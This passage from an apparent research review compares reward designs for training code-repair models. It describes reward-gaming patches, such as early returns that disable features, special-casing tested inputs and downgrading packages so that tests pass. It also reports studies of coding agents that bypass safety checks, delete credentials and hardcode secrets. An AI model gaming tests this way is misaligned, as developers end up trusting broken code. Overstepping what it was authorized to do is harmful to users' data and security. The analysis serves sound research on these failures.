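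| Excess edit distance | Repairs | Contract drift | Data-flow rewrite | Defensive generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 17.9% | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 2,083 | 29.3% | 11.4% | 34.4% |
| Above 0.3, below 0.5 | 1,506 | 32.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 36.4% | 66.8% | 67.5% |

The results in this table are the best argument that a size penalty also protects behavior outside the task. Contract drift was about 20 times as common in the largest repairs as in those with no excess. If a penalty moved a model's repairs from the largest group to the group with no excess while changing nothing else, most of the drift would disappear.

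Drift jumps to 17.9% as soon as a repair is larger than the reference patch, then only doubles over the rest of the size range. Based on these shares, about 256 repairs with an excess above 0 and up to 0.1 changed the function's contract, compared with about 193 with an excess of 0.5 or more. A penalty that removed only the extreme rewrites would leave nearly 90% of the drift.

The low rate in the first row also depends on the benchmark. Each program had one or two injected errors, so a passing patch no larger than the reference is usually the reference patch or very close to it. In a repository where a repair can go in several places, as in the `load_orders` example, a short passing patch is weaker evidence that the model made the right change. The drift labels are only moderately reliable, and the researchers did not label repairs from their penalized models.

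The two studies are compatible. A small patch that passes the tests on a broken program has probably fixed the fault without changing other behavior, but if the program was already correct, even a small patch can do harm and cannot improve it. A diff-size penalty therefore protects behavior only if the model can first locate the fault or detect that the program has none.

### Passing the tests by deleting functionality

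Deleting or disabling code can make a failing test pass. Researchers documented this before language models wrote patches, in repair systems that generate candidate patches and accept any that pass a set of tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for three such systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Because of errors in the original evaluations, most of the reported patches did not produce the right outputs on the tests used to validate them. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were incorrect, and each of these was equivalent to a single change that deletes functionality.

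Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that only deletes functionality. It produced at least as many patches that passed the validation tests, and at least as many correct patches, as each of the three earlier systems. Passing the tests was therefore little evidence that a patch had repaired a feature rather than removed it.

None of these systems used reinforcement learning or a size penalty. Whether a penalty would make deletion more common depends on how long the alternatives are. Removing a 12-line block takes 12 line edits, so a penalty discourages it. Adding a `return` statement above the block disables it with one line edit, which incurs a much smaller penalty but leaves the dead code in the file.

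For example, a 100-token function might crash when a customer uses a coupon. The reference patch replaces 12 tokens. A model inserts `return total` above the coupon code, which stops the crash but makes the function ignore every coupon. If the tests check only that the crash is gone, both patches pass. Under the formula from Zhu and colleagues, the reference patch earns 0.10. The early return has a token distance of about 0.02 and an excess of −0.10, so it earns about 0.20. The two patches would tie without the penalty, but the penalty clearly favors the one that disables coupons.

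Setting negative excess to zero would give both patches 0.10, so the early return would no longer earn more than the reference patch. Adding a test that checks the discounted price would solve the problem directly, because the early return would fail it.

Most of the training experiments use single-line bugs, which give the model little incentive to disable the feature, because the proper repair changes one line and disabling the feature changes at least one. The incentive should grow when the correct repair is long, which is also when a penalty is most likely to encourage omitted work. As with the shared default, this is a prediction from the formulas that the published experiments don't test.

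### Special-casing the tested inputs

A model can also write code that gives the right answer only for the inputs in the tests. Suppose a function wrongly counts public holidays as working days, and the only holiday test covers the week of December 21. A proper repair might take 15 lines to load and check a holiday calendar, while a one-line condition could check for that week and return the expected number.

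Both patches pass the test, so the size penalty favors the shorter one. That patch is small by every measure of size and changes nothing else in the program, but the function is still wrong for every other holiday. A developer who trusts the passing test may not find out until later.

This risk is also inferred. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the prompts never included the tests, so a model would have had to guess which inputs to special-case. An agent working in a repository can often open the test files, which makes special-casing easier. For single-line bugs, special-casing doesn't make the diff smaller, because adding a condition takes at least as many lines as the repair.

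### Actions that never enter the diff

A coding agent can run commands as well as edit files, and many of the commands' effects do not appear in the patch. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents take overeager actions when given ordinary requests. They call an action overeager if the request did not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes the environment or reads a location they had marked as sensitive. The environment includes files, running processes, network connections and the repository's history.

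In one scenario, an agent has to tidy a directory of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of a production database's credentials. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the researchers' illustration also deleted the credentials. Projects often keep such files out of version control, in which case the deletion would not appear in the diff.

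The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests with four agents (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and six underlying models. They recorded shell commands and the agents' own tool calls, and compared the file system before and after each run. The table gives the share of runs with an overeager action for five of the 24 kinds of scenario, averaged over the models available for each agent.

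| Kind of scenario | Claude Code | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a safety check | 36.7% | 3.3% | 25.6% | 35.3% |
| Changing configuration | 45.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 42.0% |
| Installing or changing packages | 20.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Deleting too much in a cleanup | 8.0% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 36.0% |
| Destroying data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 12.8% |

The first two rows include changes that would usually appear in a diff but can be very short. The forbidden actions for safety checks include removing a decorator, which is a single line above a function that can, for example, require the user to log in. A one-line configuration change can also affect a whole application. Changes to packages and data may not appear in the diff at all, because an agent can install a library or delete database records without changing any tracked file.

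These percentages are rough because each kind of scenario has only 20 to 30 examples. The agents also ran on different sets of models, so the columns don't give a fair ranking of the agents. Two people reviewed 50 of the runs and confirmed 19 of the 25 that the automatic rules had flagged. Most or all of the false alarms came from a kind of scenario that isn't in the table.

In a separate category for gaming tests, at most 1.4% of any agent's runs were overeager. That is mildly reassuring about special-casing, but the runs gave no training reward for passing tests.

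In a follow-up, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found overeager actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Their method, *SNARE*, allocates more runs to the scenarios that most often trigger the behavior, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Agents' safety rankings also differed between the two studies. OpenHands had the lowest overall rates in the first, at 0.2% to 4.5%, but OpenHands paired with one model had the highest rate in the second, at 57.2%.

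A size penalty can miss harm that is in the diff itself. In one case from *SNARE*, the task was to migrate an old database to a new structure. All four combinations of agent and model in the example copied the production database's address and credentials into the migration script, where anyone with access to the code could read them. A safe script would have used an environment variable instead. Either version takes about one line, so a penalty on lines would treat them the same.

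Neither study tested a size penalty, but a penalty on the final diff could plausibly lead an agent to make changes that the diff doesn't record. Suppose a new version of a library breaks a program, and the proper repair changes 20 lines. An agent could instead install the old version and submit an empty patch. If the tests run in the same environment, they pass, and the agent earns the full test reward with no size penalty. The user still has the new version, so their program stays broken. Applying the patch to a fresh copy of the project and its environment before grading would remove this incentive, but it would not undo changes to a live database or another outside service.

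Clearer limits on what the agent may do address these actions more directly. In 76 paired scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared prompts with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. With Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, overeager runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when they removed the statement. In the full benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in other ways, the rate was only 2.6 percentage points higher without any stated limit than with an explicit one.

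### A penalty restrains only what it measures

AI safety researchers have studied a more general form of this problem. A side-effect penalty lowers an agent's reward according to how far its actions move the world from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The designer has to choose how to measure that deviation. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability method penalizes an agent for making situations harder to reach than under the baseline. Alexander Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation instead penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals.

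A minimal-change penalty has the same structure, with the original code as the baseline and edited text as the deviation. It discourages only edits to the text, and other measures would catch different harms. Deleting the only copy of a password may not appear in the diff, but relative reachability could penalize it heavily because the earlier state can no longer be reached. Like a diff penalty, a reachability measure might barely penalize the changed default in `load_orders`, because that change is easy to reverse. Detecting it would require a reward based on running the other callers and comparing their results, as regression tests do.

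Qu and colleagues use a broad audit that compares the file system before and after a run, which would detect the deleted credentials. But they acknowledge that it can miss an agent's changes to a remote service the audit doesn't monitor.

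## Can the reward check whether each edit was needed?

A reward can check whether an edit was needed if a correct repair is already known, but the check is only as thorough as the tests. In PreciseCoder, the training method from Zhan and colleagues, a program tries each part of the model's patch separately and gives credit only for lines that help repair a fault. Models trained this way made slightly smaller edits than models trained with EA-GRPO and had pass rates two or three points higher. Other researchers use simpler checks, such as withholding the reward when a repair breaks a test that used to pass, or comparing the edited file with an exact target.

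### Testing a patch one fault at a time

The function below should return the mean of the positive numbers in a list, or 0 if there are none. It has two faults. `count` should start at 0, and the last line should divide instead of multiplying.

```python
def mean_positive(xs):
    total = 0
    count = 1
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            total += x
            count += 1
    if count == 0:
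        return 0
    return total * count
```

The reference patch corrects those two lines. Suppose a model's patch corrects them too but also changes three other lines. At the top it writes `total = 0.0` and `count = 0`, and at the bottom it writes `if not count:`, `return 0.0` and `return total / count`. All the tests pass.

PreciseCoder scores this patch in five steps:

1. Split the changed lines into blocks. Here there are two, with two lines at the top and three at the bottom.
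2. Pair each fault in the reference patch with the model's nearest block.
3. For each fault, take the reference patch, remove its correction of that fault and insert the model's block instead.
4. Run the tests on the resulting program. If they pass, the model has repaired that fault.
5. Search the block for the smallest set of lines that still makes the tests pass.

In the example, both blocks pass the fourth step. The fifth step shows that only `count = 0` is needed in the top block and only `return total / count` in the bottom block.

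The swap in the third step makes it possible to judge each block separately. If a model repairs one fault but misses the other, its program fails the tests even though one repair was correct. In the swapped program, the reference patch fixes the other fault, so the result depends only on the block being judged. The block doesn't have to match the reference patch's text, as long as it works in the same place.

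### From the checks to a reward

The results of the checks give two scores:

recall = faults repaired / faults in the program

precision = needed lines in the blocks that repaired a fault / all lines the model changed

The example patch has a recall of 2/2 and a precision of 2/5. F1 combines the two scores with the same formula as file F1, which gives 0.57 here. The final reward adds it to the test result, which is 1 or 0:

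reward = 2/3 × test result + 1/3 × F1

Zhan and colleagues set recall to 1 if the program passes all its tests, even if the swap missed a repair. The precision formula also includes a small tolerance, so if the model's shortest working repair is longer than the reference's, the extra lines still count as needed up to a limit. The tolerance doesn't apply to lines that do nothing, because the search has already removed them.

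The table applies the formula to five possible patches. The tests include a list that contains a negative number.

| Patch | Lines changed | Tests | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs both faults, nothing else | 2 | pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repairs both faults, three extra lines | 5 | pass | 0.40 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Repairs only the first fault | 1 | fail | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
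| Repairs the first, divides by `len(xs)` | 2 | fail | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A passing patch earns at least 0.67 and a failing one at most 0.33, so a failing patch can't score higher than a passing one just because it is smaller. During training, GDPO standardizes the two reward terms separately before adding them, and the chosen weight still keeps passing patches above failing ones.

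A model that changes nothing gets no reward. If it tries to fix the second fault and fails, its reward falls from 0.22 to 0.17. But a correct two-line repair gets a reward of 1, so trying raises the expected reward if it succeeds more than about 7% of the time. Under the multiplied reward from Zhong and colleagues, an attempt could need an 80% chance of success to be worthwhile.

The partial credit also helps when every answer in a group fails, which happened in 14% of groups in one of the 4B training runs. The model learns nothing from such a group under test-only training or EA-GRPO, but F1 can still give a higher score to an answer that repaired one of two faults. With F1, every answer got the same score in 39% of that run's groups, fewer than with EA-GRPO's penalty or with tests alone.

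*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) introduced the check as a way to evaluate models. It also introduced the single-line bugs that PreciseCoder trains on, with one to four in each program. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar pass rates on the benchmark, at 76.1% and 75.7%. But GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of 39.7%, compared with 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the prompt asked both for minimal edits.

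### Results on single-line bugs

The table adds PreciseCoder to the earlier comparison of test-only training and EA-GRPO by Zhan and colleagues. The 4B and 9B figures for PreciseCoder are averages over three training runs, and the other figures come from one run each.

| Model and reward | Pass@1 | Edit precision | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| 4B, EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 |
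| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |
| 9B, tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 |
| 9B, EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 |
| 9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 |
| 27B, EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 |

PreciseCoder's pass rate is close to that of test-only training at 4B and 9B and three points higher at 27B. It is 2.0 to 3.2 points higher than EA-GRPO's. Each of these differences could be due to chance, although all three favor PreciseCoder.

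Compared with test-only training, PreciseCoder raises precision by 26 to 36 points. However, EA-GRPO achieves 82% of that gain at 4B, 97% at 9B and 94% at 27B, without a reference patch or extra test runs. PreciseCoder also has an advantage on this measure because its reward includes precision directly. On single-line bugs, most of the improvement comes from favoring small edits, and checking whether each edit was needed adds a little more.

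An experiment with the models' written reasoning gives a similar result. The researchers had an untrained 27B model continue from a 9B model's reasoning about the same bug. Reasoning from the PreciseCoder models raised the 27B model's precision by an average of 10.1 points and its pass rate by 2.8 points. Reasoning from the EA-GRPO model raised precision by 11.1 points and the pass rate by 2.3.

### Which part of the reward does the work?

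Zhan and colleagues trained the 4B model with several combinations of the terms.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Edit precision | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| Tests × precision | 52.6% | 63.1% | 3.3 |
| F1 only | 50.0% | 70.1% | 2.5 |
| 2/3 tests + 1/3 precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| 2/3 tests + 1/3 recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| 2/3 tests + 1/3 F1, recall not corrected | 52.2% | 66.1% | 2.8 |
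| 2/3 tests + 1/3 F1 (PreciseCoder) | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

Adding precision alone gives very small edits, but the model's pass rate is three points lower than with the full reward. This may be because precision gives the model no extra reward for finding a second fault. In the example, a patch that repairs only the first fault has a precision of 1, the same as a complete repair.

More surprisingly, adding recall cut the average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.8 and gave the highest pass rate in the table, even though recall doesn't penalize extra lines. A likely explanation is that recall discourages broad rewrites because they often fail the swap. A block from a rewritten function may depend on variables that exist only in the rewrite, so it doesn't work inside the reference program even if the whole rewrite passes.

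That would also explain why setting recall to 1 for passing programs helps PreciseCoder. Without this correction, a valid repair loses credit when the swap fails, and the pass rate was 3.1 points lower. Both results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 0.9 points, so this comparison is more reliable than most others in the table.

The exact weight on F1 mattered little. In a separate test with ordinary GRPO, raising the weight from 0 to 1/6 increased precision from 33.4% to 63.6% and lowered the pass rate by 2.9 points. Across weights from 1/6 to 5/6, neither measure varied by more than 2.5 points. This small variation fits the earlier finding that GRPO cancels the weight in groups where every answer passes.

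### Larger bugs and whole repositories

The training used only single-line bugs in single files, but PreciseCoder also raised precision on 484 programs with multi-line or repository-level bugs, by 17 to 20 points over the untrained models. The 9B model's average edit fell from 33.9 lines to 12.0.

On SWE-bench Verified, the 9B PreciseCoder model resolved 32.7% of the issues, more than the models trained with the other two rewards. Its patches for resolved issues were also smaller, exceeding the reference patches by an average of 29%, versus 37% with EA-GRPO. PreciseCoder resolved about 23 more of the 500 issues than test-only training did. If we treat the two results as independent, this difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. At 27B, the lead was only 1.3 percentage points.

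The transfer to agents was less complete. When the 9B model edited code through tools over five turns, its precision fell to 52.6%, and its pass rate was 2.9 points below that of the model trained on tests alone. Training it in that setting raised its precision to 67.4%, with a pass rate of 56.3%.

### Damage to correct programs

PreciseCoder damaged fewer of the 1,512 correct programs than EA-GRPO did at every model size. With the standard prompt, it damaged 13.5% at 4B, 11.8% at 9B and 11.1% at 27B, which is 1.7 to 5.5 points lower than EA-GRPO. It also damaged fewer than test-only training did at 4B and 27B, but the two were nearly equal at 9B.

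PreciseCoder improves on test-only training because it edits fewer correct programs. It returned 46% to 52% of them unchanged. It broke 20% to 26% of those it did edit, compared with 16% to 22% for the models trained on tests alone. In one 9B run, those edits averaged only 1.1 lines. Learning which edits a buggy program needs apparently makes a model less likely to edit a correct one, but its mistaken edits are still harmful.

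When the prompt told the model to check for bugs first, the damage rates fell to 7.6%, 7.4% and 5.8%, below those of test-only training at every size. The 27B PreciseCoder model broke 8.9% of the repositories where the developers' fix was already in place, fewer than the untrained model or the one trained on tests alone.

### Rewarding repairs that break nothing

A simpler check tests whether a repair did any harm, but not whether each line was needed. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use one in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* to train a system called FixAudit on programming-contest problems. The model receives a faulty program and one test that the program fails. The reward is 1 if the repaired program passes that test and every test the original passed, including hidden ones, and 0 otherwise.

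The original `mean_positive` correctly returns 0 for `[-1]`, but returns 8 instead of 4 for `[4]`. Suppose the model has to fix the second case. Setting `count` to 0 makes `[4]` work and breaks nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, even though `[2, 4]` still gives the wrong mean. Another patch corrects both faults but deletes the check for `count == 0`. It gets `[4]` and `[2, 4]` right, but `[-1]` now causes a division by zero, so the patch earns 0.

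A program that passes every test can't have broken one, so the condition matters only for partial repairs. A partial repair earns credit for making failing tests pass only if it doesn't break tests that passed before. Returning the faulty program unchanged earns 0. This avoids the incentive to do nothing, which partial credit for already passing tests can create.

In a second round, another role of the same model, the Auditor, reads the repaired program and writes a new test to expose any remaining bug. The model then repairs the program again for a graded reward:

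reward = min(1, 0.1 × newly passed hidden tests) + (1 if all hidden tests pass, otherwise 0)

The reward is again 0 if the repair breaks a test that passed before. In one of the researchers' examples, changing `c > 0` to `c >= 0` raised the number of hidden tests passed from 13 of 15 to all 15, which would earn a reward of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

With a 7B model, FixAudit solved an average of 34.7% of problems across four benchmarks. CURE, an earlier method that generates many programs and selects among them with generated tests, solved 23.1% with the same base model. Tang and colleagues didn't run an ablation without the condition against breaking tests, so its contribution is unknown. They also don't report edit size. The reward gives a complete rewrite the same score as a one-character repair if both have the same test results.

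An earlier system, described in *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2022), looked for harm that the developers' tests miss by running extra tests generated automatically from the reference program. A patch scored 0.4 if it passed the developers' tests and 0.6 if it also passed the generated ones. An unchanged program scored −0.4, lower than code that didn't compile. The score adjusted the model's ordinary training loss rather than serving as a reinforcement-learning reward. Adding this training stage raised the number of bugs repaired from 193 to 207 out of 901, but that gain reflects all the feedback from compiling and testing, not only the extra tests.

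### Penalizing side effects against an exact target

The reward doesn't need tests when the correct output is known exactly, such as when a model inserts a finished snippet into a file. The *AiXapply* reward subtracts 0.25 for each wrong line inside the target region and 0.35 for each changed line outside it.

One mistake inside the region therefore leaves a reward of 0.75, and one stray change leaves 0.65. Three stray changes reduce the reward to its minimum of 0, so 300 stray changes get the same reward as three.

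The results don't show that the heavier penalty reduced side effects. The model trained with this reward produced the right file in 93.8% of 1,637 cases, compared with 94.4% for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Side effects made up a smaller share of the reinforcement-learning model's classified errors (36% versus 42%), but it made more errors, so each model had about 38 side-effect errors. On 51 very long files, the reinforcement-learning model was correct 64.7% of the time and the supervised model 84.3%.

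It did better on an unfamiliar task, applying changes written as standard diffs, scoring 66.4% compared with the fine-tuned model's 47.9%. The developers also preferred it in internal tests on their own projects and deployed it. But they don't report training a version with equal penalties for the two kinds of error, so the effect of penalizing side effects more heavily remains untested.

### When a correct repair fails the check

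An exact target can exclude repairs that work equally well. Ye and colleagues give an example from a mathematics library, where the developer's fix contained `-0.5 * dim`. The equivalent `-dim / 2d` had a training loss of 0.42, while `-d * dim`, which doesn't compile, had a loss of 0.12 because it differs from the fix by a single token. *AiXapply* acknowledges that its comparison may also reject rewrites that preserve behavior.

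PreciseCoder can credit a repair whose text differs from the reference, but the repair must be in roughly the same place. In `mean_positive`, a model could leave `count = 1` alone and write `if count == 1:` and `return total / (count - 1)` at the end. This patch is correct and, like the reference, changes two lines. But if the scoring program pairs both lines with the second fault and inserts them after the reference's `count = 0`, the tests fail. Precision and F1 are then 0, and the patch earns 0.67, the lowest score a passing patch can get. A penalty on the number of changed lines would be the same for both patches.

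The swap also assumes that the faults are independent, so that a block from one patch works alongside blocks from another. The benchmark's single-line bugs are spaced at least three lines apart to encourage this. But changes across a repository often depend on each other. If the developer adds a helper function called `load` and the model calls its version `fetch`, the model's calls to `fetch` would fail in the developer's version, even though the model's complete patch is correct. Repository-level training would need a way to swap such changes together.

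### Reference repairs and extra test runs

PreciseCoder needs a reference repair for every training task. Zhan and colleagues suggest using a developer's patch or, where none exists, a model's repair that passes the tests. FixAudit needs a reference solution and hidden tests, which are common for contest problems but rare for everyday code.

Checking blocks also takes more test runs, at least one for each fault and others to find the smallest working part. A ten-line block has 1,023 non-empty subsets of lines, so trying them all would be slow. Zhan and colleagues report that the checks add about 5% to 7% to training time, and that saving the results of earlier checks reduces the added time. Their training programs are single files with quick tests. The checks could add much more time in a repository whose tests take minutes to run.

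### Needed by the tests

PreciseCoder can identify a line as needed only if a test fails without it. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, every injected bug makes at least one test fail, so the tests can detect each required repair. An incorrect repair can still pass the tests, and the paper estimates that this happens in 1.85% of cases.

Ordinary requests can include work that no test covers. Suppose a task has two parts, each requiring one line, and the tests check only the first. A complete patch changes both lines, but if the search can discard the untested line, the patch has a precision of 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.89. A patch that leaves out the second part has a precision of 1 and earns a reward of 1. A reward based on tests alone would score the two patches equally, so here the check for unnecessary edits encourages the model to leave work undone.

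Better tests would reduce this problem, but generating them automatically introduces errors. Tang and colleagues found that 24% of the Auditor's tests on one benchmark and 29% on another had the wrong expected output. They therefore gave the model these tests as hints and based the reward on the trusted hidden tests. When they instead required the model to pass the generated tests, the share of problems solved fell from 34.7% to 31.1%.
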